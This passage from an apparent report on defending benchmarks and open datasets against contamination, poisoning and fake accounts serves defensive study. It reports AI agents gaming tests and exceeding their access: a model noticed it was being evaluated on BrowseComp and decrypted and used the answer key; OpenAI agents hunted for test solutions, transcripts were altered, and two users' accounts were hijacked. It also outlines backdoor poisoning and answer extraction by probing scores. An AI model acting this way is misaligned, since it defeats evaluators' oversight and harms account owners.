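The older remedy was a leaderboard that kept the answers on its own server and returned only a score. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, found that few people used such leaderboards. For five leaderboards picked at random, the developers of an average of 4.2 models had cited the dataset but reported scores on the practice questions instead of submitting results. The test questions also stay public, so a developer's staff may label them without knowing they belong to a test.

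Scores can leak the answers too. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and returns an exact score, a cheat can submit one set of guesses, then change one guess at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This reveals every answer in at most 101 submissions. A host can prevent this by limiting submissions.

Jacovi and colleagues recommended an easier method, which is to encrypt the test file and publish the password beside it, under a licence that forbids sharing altered versions. They warned against compressing the file without a password, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. They assumed that developers would cooperate, and left it to other researchers to find defences against cheating.

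They also pointed out that a private question stops being private once someone sends it to a company's model, because the company may keep it for training. They advised refusing to test such models until the company promised to exclude the data.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways a model's score can be inflated, and keeping the test set private prevents only one of them, the presence of the questions in the training data. If a medical test is written from published case reports, the model may have read the reports. If a model has trained on news of the outcome it is asked to forecast, the question tests its memory instead. A model may also have seen so many similar puzzles that it recognises the template, or it may find the answer while the test is running.

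Developers rarely say what they have done about any of this. Of 38 system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and outside evaluations, 5% fully described their controls against direct leaks, and none covered all five routes. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but with 60% of the entries blank, information is clearly lacking.

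### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them before training. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, according to *Reasons to care about canary strings*. Many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string in their own so that a filter for BIG-bench's string would catch their files too.

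A canary can also reveal copying. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has

16^32 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

possible values, so a model that recites it has almost certainly seen it. It may have seen it in a blog post about the benchmark, though, and never read the questions.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all recite the BIG-bench canary string. Google chooses to search its training data for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter by canary string. *Reasons to care about canary strings* argues that this method is weaker because it misses discussions and transcripts that do not quote a question. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger because it also catches copies that have lost their canary string. Both arguments have merit, and a developer could easily use both methods.

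Claude Opus 4.5 is the more puzzling case, because Anthropic does filter by canary. The model's system card describes three filters, which drop documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark, or contain a canary. Rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, still got through, along with official solutions and answers written by other models. On one question, the model derived a wrong fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but gave the sum as 237, the correct answer.

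A canary protects only the copies that include it, and people who paraphrase a question or post a solution normally leave it out. Anthropic therefore asks people who publish models' answers to benchmark questions to attach a canary to the answers too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would no longer report scores on this popular programming test. Its 500 problems come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem statements. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and exact fix when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so a second model checked for this and staff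 reviewed the strongest examples.

OpenAI now advises benchmark makers to password-protect their datasets, and developers to strictly filter out training data that contains canary strings. It also favours tests that experts write privately, although these are expensive.

Outsiders can sometimes detect contamination without a marker. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shows a model a few examples from a dataset before testing it on others. The examples usually make the model more confident if the dataset is new to it, but can make it less confident if it has trained on the data.

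### Answers that models found during a test

Passwords and canaries were meant for crawlers that copy text without understanding it. An AI agent that can search the web and run programs may be able to get around them. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was being evaluated during a web-search test called BrowseComp. It then identified the test, decrypted the answer key and used the answers.

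The effect on the scores was small. After improving its checks, Anthropic found three more such solutions in the model's best single-agent run, marked them wrong and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several agents, it found 11. When it blocked the leaking pages and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The model could have found most of those answers without the leaks, so the main damage to the benchmark is that readers can no longer tell from a score alone how the model reached its answers.

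Most agents do not need to decrypt anything, because the answers to older tests are on the open web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, a widely copied exam set, the agent came across both the question and its answer in nearly a quarter of cases, and got about 97.5% of those right. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam set.

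Wang and colleagues estimate that such finds raised scores by up to 4%. The 4% figure comes from a set of only 149 questions, so it depends on a handful of answers. The effect is also hard to isolate, because an agent probably searches longer when a question is difficult.

Test makers can keep an agent away from the answers by giving it a closed library. BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp that Anthropic has also used, limits the search to about 100,000 documents that people have checked. Results are also easier to repeat because the documents don't change. Without a closed library, evaluators have to read the record of what the agent searched for and opened, and that record may be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's models were looking for test solutions. The investigation found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues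 also don't count an instruction to leave the answers alone as a control, because it only works if the system under test obeys.

### Secret samples for checking contributions

A project that accepts data from strangers can test it against examples that only the curators know. For example, a group that collects translations from volunteers might have 1,000 sentence pairs that professionals have checked. For each new batch, it trains one small model with the batch and one without, and rejects the batch if the model trained with it does worse on the 1,000 pairs. An attacker who knew the pairs could design a batch that passes this test but makes the model translate other sentences badly.

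The test catches only damage to ordinary translations. A backdoor would pass because the trusted sample does not contain the trigger. Each decision also gives the attacker a little information about the sample, and an attacker with many accounts can learn more by submitting hundreds of slightly different batches. The group can slow this learning by deciding on many batches at once and regularly replacing part of the sample.

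Curators can also check the contributors, by mixing questions with known answers into their work. If a contributor falsifies a share f of the answers at random, and m of the questions are checks, nobody notices with probability

(1 − f)^m

For a contributor who falsifies 5%, 20 checks leave a 36% chance of escape, and 60 checks leave about 5%.

The calculation assumes that the contributor cannot recognise the checks. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem for models that learn from DNA. The researchers planted 100 random sequences in the training data to test whether models memorise them. The planted sequences were 64 letters long and the real ones 256, so anyone who inspected the data could have removed the planted ones by length alone. A developer who did that would pass the audit whatever the model had memorised.

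### Decoys

A decoy is a page, file or password that has no legitimate use, so anyone who opens or uses it attracts suspicion. A library might hide a link on a page and use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to follow it. Search engines that respect the file will not follow the link, and the library can block or slow down anything that does. Screen-reading software may read the link aloud, so the link needs text warning people not to follow it.

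Decoy links work badly against the swarms that trouble libraries, because each address in a swarm may request only a few pages. If 2% of links are decoys, an address that follows three links at random has a 6% chance of hitting at least one, compared with 98% for an address that follows 200.

The text on decoy pages needs care, because nonsense or false statements meant to punish scrapers can end up in public training collections. The site has then tampered with a shared resource to protect its own, and harmed everyone who uses the data.

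Planted passwords are more promising. In July, low-priority alerts failed to warn Hugging Face in time. An alert from a fake password can have the highest priority, because no employee or program has a reason to use that password. If 5 of 100 stored passwords are fake and an intruder tries 20 at random, the calculated chance of at least one alert is 68%. An intruder who notices that some passwords look unused will be more likely to avoid the fakes.

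Benchmark makers can plant a false answer key where only someone trying to cheat would look. If a model gives the same ten unusual wrong answers as the key, the match is probably not a coincidence.

Decoys can also dilute an attack. A curator could publish a list of ten million candidate pages and secretly pick one million for the dataset. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to plant about 2,500 among the candidates, ten times as many. Anyone who can generate text automatically could still produce that many pages with little effort.

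### Secret keys and secret designs

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the machine or the manual, as long as the key stays secret. Security specialists have since applied the principle to most other systems, and they criticise systems that depend on a secret design as "security by obscurity".

People can replace a leaked key in minutes, but may need months to replace a leaked design. A design is also harder to keep secret, because many employees and former employees know it. When a design is public, outsiders can find its flaws and report them.

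A random snapshot order meets Kerckhoffs's standard because everyone can know the method, and the only secret is the random number that determines the order. The curator can publish the number's hash before the run and the number itself afterwards, so that outsiders can check that nobody arranged the order to favour someone. A fixed timetable that the curator doesn't announce fails the standard because an attacker could work it out after one or two snapshots, just as Carlini and colleagues worked out Wikipedia's copying times from the public record of edits.

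Defenders of obscurity reply that it can be useful even when it is imperfect. If corrupting a dataset is worth $1,000 to an attacker and finding the right moment costs $2,000, the attacker will probably choose something else. Obscurity can also delay attackers, which gives the curator more time to notice them searching for the target. This is a reasonable argument for adding obscurity to other defences, as long as nobody relaxes those defences because of it.

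AI agents weaken the argument for obscurity every year. Obscurity often works by making the search tedious, and an agent can do tedious work cheaply and persistently, as in the July intrusion. Secrets that depend on a long random number are not weakened in this way, because no amount of searching is enough to guess one.

### The cost to outside checks

Hiding data also keeps honest people from finding mistakes in it. OpenAI had experts examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which experts had already reviewed once. Any outsider could have found the same faults, because the problems were public. If the problems had been private, users would have had to rely on the benchmark's owner to look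 for faults and disclose them.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. That is difficult when outsiders are not allowed to see the questions. Hiding a dataset's sources causes a similar problem, because researchers cannot trace an error to a website if they do not know which websites the curator used.

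Curators can make secrets temporary so that outsiders can check the data later. A test maker can publish the hash of a private question set before using it, and release the questions when a new set replaces them. Anyone can then confirm that these were the original questions and look for faults, though only after people have acted on the scores. A dataset's curator can keep the next list of sources secret until collection ends, then publish it with the data.

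In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried a way to keep a test secret from the company whose model is being tested. Previously, either the evaluator had to show the company its questions, or the company had to hand over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes putting the questions and the model in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator should not be able to read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither their questions nor the model's answers.

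The pilot used a small model. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the security of the hardware and of Google's data centre, but they no longer had to trust a promise to delete their questions. Reuel and colleagues list the protection of evaluation data among the open problems of AI governance, and enclaves solve much of it. Enclaves do not help the public, who still have to trust the evaluators about the quality of the questions.

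## Access that depends on a user's record

A platform can let anyone see its data but restrict who may change it. Most open platforms don't know who their contributors are, so they judge an account by its age, its past contributions or the members who vouch for it. Accounts with a good enough record can do things that others can't, such as edit a contested article, send more requests or download a restricted file.

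### Rules on four platforms

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages without logging in, according to Wikipedia's page on user access levels. Administrators can restrict a page that vandals keep attacking, and Wikipedia's protection policy sets these levels for the English edition:

| Protection | Who can edit |
|---|---|
| Pending changes | Anyone, but most readers don't see edits by new or unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them |
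| Semi-protection | Accounts at least 4 days old with at least 10 edits |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits |
| Template protection | Administrators and approved template editors |
| Full protection | Administrators |

Until May 2026, the four-day wait to edit semi-protected pages was counted from registration. A vandal could register accounts in bulk, leave them unused until the wait was over and then make the required ten edits within minutes. Since 5 May, the wait has been counted from an account's first edit, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit*. This gives other editors four days to check a new account's edits. The change did not affect the 30-day rule.

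These levels do little against frontrunning, because the policy forbids administrators from protecting most pages before trouble starts. Anyone can edit the neglected articles where a false edit survives longest. In May 2025, semi-protection covered about 18,100 articles and extended confirmed protection about 7,800, according to Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025). Together, these are less than 0.4% of roughly seven million articles.

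Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their own field, whereas a university email address used to be enough (Jones, 2026). arXiv made the change because fraudulent submissions were increasing. Mathematicians can still be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. Endorsers must have recent papers on arXiv. They check that the work belongs in the field, not that it is correct, and arXiv can revoke an endorsement if the submitter breaks its rules.

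Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, has required newcomers to get a maintainer's approval before proposing code since early 2026. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, wrote a tool called Vouch, which keeps a public list of approved contributors. A newcomer first explains the change they want to make, and a maintainer who is satisfied adds them to the list. The tool automatically closes code proposals from anyone else. Hashimoto introduced the rule because AI had made it easy to produce contributions that look plausible but are poor.

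On Hugging Face, a repository's owner can restrict who downloads it, which the platform calls gating. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that the default setting approves every request immediately, provided the user shares a username and email address with the owner. This gives the owner a list of users but does not keep anyone out. Owners can instead approve each request by hand, ask for details such as a company or country, and withdraw access at any time without notice. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the same system for models.

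Gating a model restricts access only to the official copy. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a 2024 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user had waited a long time for access to several Llama models, and someone replied that another account offered the same models without a gate.

Hugging Face also gives some users larger request quotas, but these depend on what they pay, not on how they have behaved. In September 2025, a free account could make 5,000 file requests in each five-minute window. An organisation on the most expensive plan could make 100,000, or more if it registered its network addresses. Someone with 20 free accounts could therefore also make 100,000 requests in each window.

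### Why communities distrust new accounts

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, named the problem of multiple accounts in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He asked whether the members of a network can tell, without a central authority, that two accounts belong to different people. One possible test is to give every account a task that takes up a whole computer. Suppose that an attacker has ρ times the computing resources of the weakest honest member. Douceur proved that the attacker can then pass as

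g = ⌊ρ⌋

different members, where ⌊ρ⌋ means ρ rounded down. If the weakest member has an old phone and the attacker's machines are 1,000 times as fast, the attacker can run 1,000 accounts. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can take it for one account after another, without limit.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. If a network admits anyone whom q members vouch for, q dishonest members can admit as many false accounts as they like, and arXiv requires only one endorser. Douceur concluded that networks without a central authority cannot prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. His result does not cover arXiv, which has a central authority that can suspend a careless endorser. A platform with an operator can do better, but only if the operator can tell people apart, and an email address is not enough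 for that.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models a community that cannot stop its members from returning under new names. Members meet in pairs and can either cooperate or cheat. Suppose each member gains 1 when both cooperate, a cheat gains 2 while the victim loses 1, and both get nothing if both cheat. If the community treats newcomers as well as old members, a cheat can gain 2, change names and do it again in every round. Honest members never earn more than 1 a round, so cooperation collapses.

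A community can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues. In their first round, newcomers have to cooperate while established members take advantage of them, so each newcomer loses 1. Someone who cheats once and then returns under a new name gets

2 + (−1) = 1

over two rounds, compared with 2 for staying honest, so cheating no longer pays. Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free, no other arrangement produces substantially more cooperation. Honest newcomers bear the cost, because they cannot prove that they aren't old cheats with new names. Wikipedia's 500 edits and Ghostty's closed proposals are dues of this kind.

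Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce the dues. One is to charge an entry fee, which also excludes honest people who cannot afford it. The other is to give each person a free name that they cannot replace. A trusted organisation would issue each person exactly one name per community, using blind signatures (the method behind anonymous tokens) so that it would not know which name belonged to whom.

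### EigenTrust on a network of five

Members can also rate each other, but an attacker's accounts can rate one another highly. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed weighting each rating by the rater's reputation. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where many downloads were fake.

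Each user i counts the good files and the bad files received from user j, and subtracts the second number from the first. The method replaces negative results with zero and scales the rest so that each user's ratings add up to 1. The rating that i gives j is called c_ij. The trust scores then follow from

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- t is the list of everyone's trust scores, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of ratings, with one row for each rater. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that each row holds the ratings one user has received.
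- Cᵀt gives each user the sum of those ratings, each multiplied by the rater's own score.
- p divides a total of 1 among a few members whom the operators trust from the start.
- a is the share of all trust that goes back to those members in every round.

Because t appears on both sides, a computer starts with t = p and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

Suppose Ada, Bo and Dina are honest, and one attacker runs accounts X and Y. X has given Bo a few good files, so Bo trusts X a little. X and Y give all their trust to each other.

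| Rater | Ada | Bo | Dina | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bo | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dina | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The operators trust only Ada in advance, and a is 0.2. The equation for X, for example, is

t_X = 0.8 × (0.1 × t_Bo + t_Y)

Solving all five equations gives Ada 39.9% of the trust, Bo 25.6%, Dina 24.2%, X 5.7% and Y 4.6%. Without the term ap, X and Y would end up with all of it, because a little trust reaches them from Bo in every round and none ever leaves. With that term, the attacker's total is

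G = L × (1 − a)/a

where L is the trust that outsiders place in the attacker's accounts. Here L is 0.1 × 25.6%, or 2.56%, and G is four times that, 10.3%.

The formula does not include the number of accounts, so if the attacker adds 1,000 accounts that only praise X, the group's total stays at 10.3%. Hugging Face could use a method like this to weight the likes behind its trending list. The fake Privacy Filter's 667 likes would then have counted for little if they came from accounts that no established user trusted.

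Increasing a weakens the attacker but gives more influence to the members the operators picked. At a = 0.5, X and Y have only 2% of the trust, but Ada alone has 60%. Anyone who steals Ada's account gets that trust too.

An attacker can also increase L by doing good work. Suppose X supplies excellent files for a year, until Bo and Dina each give half their trust to X and the other half to Ada. With a at 0.2 again, X has 26% of the trust, almost as much as Ada's 29%, and the attacker's two accounts together have 47%. The formula cannot distinguish X from an honest contributor because X has so far behaved like one. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, which included such "spies", the method greatly reduced the number of fake files even when malicious users worked together. But a user can recognise a fake song by listening to it, whereas few people can recognise a backdoor by reading a document,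 so poisoned data may keep getting good ratings.

Newcomers have no ratings and would never get any if everyone downloaded only from trusted users. Kamvar and colleagues therefore directed one download request in ten to a user with a score of zero.

### The price of fifty accounts

Suppose that a public dataset lets each new account add five documents. An attacker who wants to plant 250, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, needs

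250 / 5 = 50 accounts

At an assumed price of $2 each, they cost $100.

A waiting period alone doesn't raise the cost of an attack, since the attacker can register all 50 accounts on the same day and wait. It helps only if moderators find some of the accounts during the wait. If moderators block 1% of the waiting accounts each day, 74% survive for 30 days, so the attacker has to register 68 to have 50 left.

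A refundable deposit has a similar weakness. If each account has to leave $20 for 90 days, an attacker needs $1,000 for 50 accounts but gets it back if nobody notices. Borrowing that money at 5% annual interest costs about $12. The deposit is expensive only if the platform catches accounts and keeps their money. If it catches 30% of them, the attacker needs 72 accounts to end up with 50, and loses 22 deposits, or $440.

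Proof of personhood means showing that an account belongs to a person who has no other account on the site. If a site requires it, an attacker who wants 50 accounts has to find 50 people willing to lend their identities, perhaps for $30 each.

| Rule for new accounts | Accounts needed | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five documents each | 50 | $100 |
| The same, after 30 days | 68 | $136 |
| The same, after 90 days | 124 | $248 |
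| The same, with a $20 deposit | 72 | $584 |
| The same, with proof of personhood | 50 | $1,600 |

All the prices and detection rates are assumptions, but the order is probably right for most platforms. Even $1,600 would not deter a state or a large competitor, though it might deter a vandal. An attacker who recruits 50 people also creates 50 potential witnesses.

Rewarding good conduct too generously can undo this protection. If an account with 500 accepted contributions may add unlimited documents, the attacker needs only one such account. At one minute each, 500 easy corrections take a little over eight hours, or about $83 of work at $10 an hour. That is less than the 50 new accounts cost, and an AI agent could do the work for less. The platform can avoid this by capping trusted accounts too. If the cap were 25 documents a month, the attacker would need ten trusted accounts, or ten months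 with one.

Several systems combine deposits with reputation. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) surveys projects that use blockchains (shared ledgers without a central owner) to build AI. One, Fraction AI, gives priority and higher rewards to contributors with a good reputation, while those who submit poor data lose reputation and possibly their deposit. Another, Vana, pays people according to how much their data improves a model. Scoring data this way would penalise junk but probably not a backdoor, which hardly changes a model's performance on ordinary tests. Lui and colleagues also warn that a permanent record of contributions cannot by itself prevent poisoning.

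### One account per person

Proof of personhood can rest on a government document, a body measurement or a meeting in person. The company behind World, for example, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. A 2024 paper by Adler and colleagues, *Personhood credentials*, describes how a person could prove this to a website without revealing who they are. An issuer checks each applicant and gives nobody more than one credential. The person's software then computes a different name for every site:

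n = H(s ‖ site)

H is a hash function, s is a secret stored with the credential, and "site" is the site's name. The software also proves, without revealing s, that s belongs to a valid credential. A person always gets the same name on a given site, so a ban there lasts. Two sites cannot tell from the names that they share a visitor. This is close to the free, irreplaceable name that Friedman and Resnick described.

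If a site accepts credentials from five organisations that do not compare their records, one person can get five accounts, and an attacker who wants 50 accounts needs ten helpers instead of 50. Accepting only one issuer prevents this but gives that issuer power over who may take part. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so a site that relies on government documents shuts them out. A permanent name also makes an unfair ban more serious, because the banned person cannot start again under a new one.

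A credential shows that one person is behind an account, but not what that person intends. It also doesn't show who is using the account, since the owner may have rented out the credential.

### Patient attackers and stolen accounts

The best-known patient attack targeted XZ Utils, a small set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained them for years. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small improvement in October 2021, followed by many other useful changes. In 2022, people with almost no other history online complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over some control. Many investigators suspect that the attacker also posed as these people. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish releases.

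In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor could have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

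Jia Tan would have met every standard based on account age, contributions or endorsement. The false complaints show that an attacker can also use accounts that take little work to create to speed up the promotion of one that takes much more. The attack still cost far more than $100. If one programmer on $100,000 a year spent half of their time on the project for 28 months, it cost nearly $120,000. So a demanding record requirement may keep out casual attackers, but not a patient and well-funded one.

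An attacker can get a good record much faster by taking over a trusted user's account than by building one. In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most popular packages on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code, received an email that seemed to come from npm and asked him to update his two-factor login. He entered his password and one-time code on the fake site it linked to, and the attackers then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. A hardware key that works only on the genuine site would have protected him.

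AI software had the same problem in March 2026, when attackers used LiteLLM's own publishing credentials to upload a malicious release to PyPI. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the credentials leaked through the compromised Trivy scanner. Users who trusted LiteLLM for its long record had no reason to suspect the new version.

Attackers can also buy an account that already has a good record. An administrator in Wikipedia's 2025 debate described a thriving black market in old accounts and quoted a buyer who wanted one with extended confirmed rights and a clean history. He suggested that Wikipedia remove these rights from accounts that have been inactive for a year and restore them on request. Another editor replied that someone who had bought an account could make that request too. The change would still help a little, because other editors would probably watch an account that had just asked for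 its rights back.

The platform can also limit what a trusted account can do without review. It might let the account fix typing errors immediately but hold a new program, or a sudden batch of 250 documents, until a second person has looked at it. This would have slowed the LiteLLM thieves. It would have worked against Jia Tan only if the reviewer had enough time and skill to find carefully hidden code, and XZ Utils had nobody to spare for that.

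### The cost to newcomers

The same debate was about a proposal to raise Wikipedia's extended confirmed requirement from 30 days to 90. Administrators had eventually blocked about 13% of all accounts that reached this status. They had blocked more than a third of those that reached it as soon as the 30 days were over, and many of these belonged to people whom Wikipedia had already banned.

Speed is therefore a useful warning sign, but a poor basis for a general rule. About 10% of the blocked accounts had reached the status that early, compared with 2.5% of the others. These figures imply that

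(0.13 × 0.10) / (0.13 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.025) ≈ 37%

of the fast accounts ended up blocked, so nearly two thirds did not. A rule aimed at fast accounts would also miss the 90% of blocked accounts that took longer.

Most participants opposed the change, and the requirement stayed at 30 days. Many argued that people willing to wait 30 days to cause trouble would also wait 90. Another objection was that Wikimedia deletes its logs of users' internet addresses after 90 days, so a longer wait could mean losing the evidence that connects a new account with a banned one. The editor who proposed the change pointed out that the median user takes about a year to reach 500 edits and would not notice the difference. But the few honest people who would notice are the most active newcomers, whom Wikipedia most needs to keep.

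Some editors wanted to require more edits instead. About a third of the people who reach 500 edits don't reach 1,000, so doubling the requirement would exclude them. A banned user who makes the edits with a script would only have to run it for longer.

For six months from September 2017, the English Wikipedia tested a rule that only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could create articles. *Post trial Research Report* found no effect on how active new accounts were in their first 30 days, or on the share that made at least one edit. Editors had to delete fewer new articles. Newcomers could still edit existing articles and write drafts, which may be why their activity did not fall.

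Broader restrictions do more harm. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw studied 136 wikis that began requiring people to log in before editing. The requirement deterred a large share of bad contributions, but most of the contributions it deterred were good. Even registered users contributed less. The study is good evidence that the requirement caused these declines, because it compares each wiki before and after a sudden change. Most of these wikis were much smaller than Wikipedia, though, and a large site with many volunteers may lose less.

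One editor in the 2025 debate argued that if so many of the accounts that get past the barriers quickly belong to banned users, the barriers may already be too high for anyone but experienced or paid editors to do so. Another had sampled thousands of articles on Israel and Palestine, which only extended confirmed users may edit, and found no drop in the number of contributors. Both could be right, since a subject may keep attracting contributors while a smaller share of them are newcomers.

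Endorsement also burdens newcomers who know nobody in the field. Monperrus, a software researcher, asks strangers for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before he endorses them. At least one astronomer refuses all requests because he has no time to read them. A student whose supervisor publishes on arXiv can get an endorsement in a day, while an equally good researcher without such contacts may have to write to one stranger after another. Submissions kept rising during 2026 despite the endorsement rule, and arXiv added its monthly cap in October, although nobody knows how many more papers it would have received without the rule.

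### AI agents with accountable owners

AI agents make every kind of record easier to produce. One person can start 1,000 agents in a few minutes, and each can make sensible edits for months. Several proposals therefore aim to link an agent to a person or company responsible for it. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify AI agents and control what they may do.

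In October, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, proposed a more detailed scheme with four layers:

| Layer | What it records | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fingerprint | A hash of the model and details of its design | A false account of which model the agent uses |
| Behavioural fingerprint | How the agent normally performs | A secret switch to another model |
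| Cryptographic identity | A key with which the agent proves its identity | Impersonation |
| Delegation | Who owns the agent, what it may do and until when | An owner who denies responsibility |

Suppose a library registers an agent to correct catalogue entries on a shared site for 30 days. The agent signs each correction, and the site checks the signature, the expiry date and the permission. If the agent tries to delete an entry, the site can refuse, because the library delegated only corrections.

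Ramil and colleagues criticise earlier schemes that rely on reputation, because an agent can earn a good score and then switch to a malicious model. Their second layer is meant to detect the switch from changes in behaviour. This might work for a crude replacement, but a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. The first layer cannot rule out such a switch, because the scheme does not require special hardware to show which model is running, so an owner could register the hash of one model and run another that behaves almost identically.

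The last layer is the most useful for open resources. A site could give each owner one quota, whether the owner runs one agent or 1,000. When OpenAI's agents sent millions of requests to Wikimedia's servers, Wikimedia would have known at once whom to contact if the requests had carried the owner's signed name, and it could have slowed all the agents together. OpenAI would have had good reason to cooperate, as would most companies whose agents cause trouble by accident.

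A malicious owner has no such reason, and can leave the agent's requests unsigned so that the agent passes as a human visitor. The scheme also relies on existing logins to identify human owners. If an email account is enough to register as an owner, someone with 50 email accounts can register as 50 owners, each with a quota and a clean record.

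## Sanctions and repair after an attack

An attacker who gets past every access rule may still face a serious penalty, but only if someone detects the attack, traces it to a person or organisation, and imposes the penalty. Repair depends only on detection, since a curator can remove a poisoned file without learning who planted it.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain from a crime against the punishment they can expect. By that reasoning, an attack pays when

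G > c + pS

where G is the attacker's gain, c is the cost of the attack, p is the chance of punishment and S is the size of the penalty. Suppose that an attack costs nothing, brings in $1,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty is

0.05 × 10,000 = $500

so the attacker comes out $500 ahead on average, and deterrence fails.

A 5% chance of punishment is not especially pessimistic. Suppose a platform detects half of all attacks and traces 40% of those. If courts can reach half of the attackers it has traced, and half of those cases succeed, then

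p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Doubling any one of these four rates would raise the expected penalty to $1,000, just enough to cancel the gain. Doubling the penalty itself would raise it by the same amount, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that offenders respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment.

Several common circumstances shrink the expected penalty further (the figures are illustrative):

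| Circumstance | p | S as the attacker sees it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |
| The penalty comes three years later, and the attacker discounts the future by 20% a year | 5% | $5,787 | $289 |
| The attacker lives in a country that rarely cooperates | 0.5% | $10,000 | $50 |
| The only penalty is losing a $2 account | 100% | $2 | $2 |

Even perfect detection achieves almost nothing when attackers can discard their accounts and open new ones. Large fines are also limited, because a court cannot collect more than the attacker owns.

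Attribution is often the weakest step. Investigators have not publicly identified the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor or the ARTEX agent's malicious models. A careful poisoner may also escape detection for years.

### Bans, deletions and blocks

Platforms can ban accounts and delete uploads without waiting for a court, as Hugging Face did with the ARTEX agent's repositories. But deletion can destroy evidence unless staff keep a copy for investigators.

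A ban can also punish the wrong person. OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts weeks before the July intrusion and used them to send malformed files to the platform, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). A permanent ban would have punished the two victims, so freezing the accounts until their owners had new passwords would have been better.

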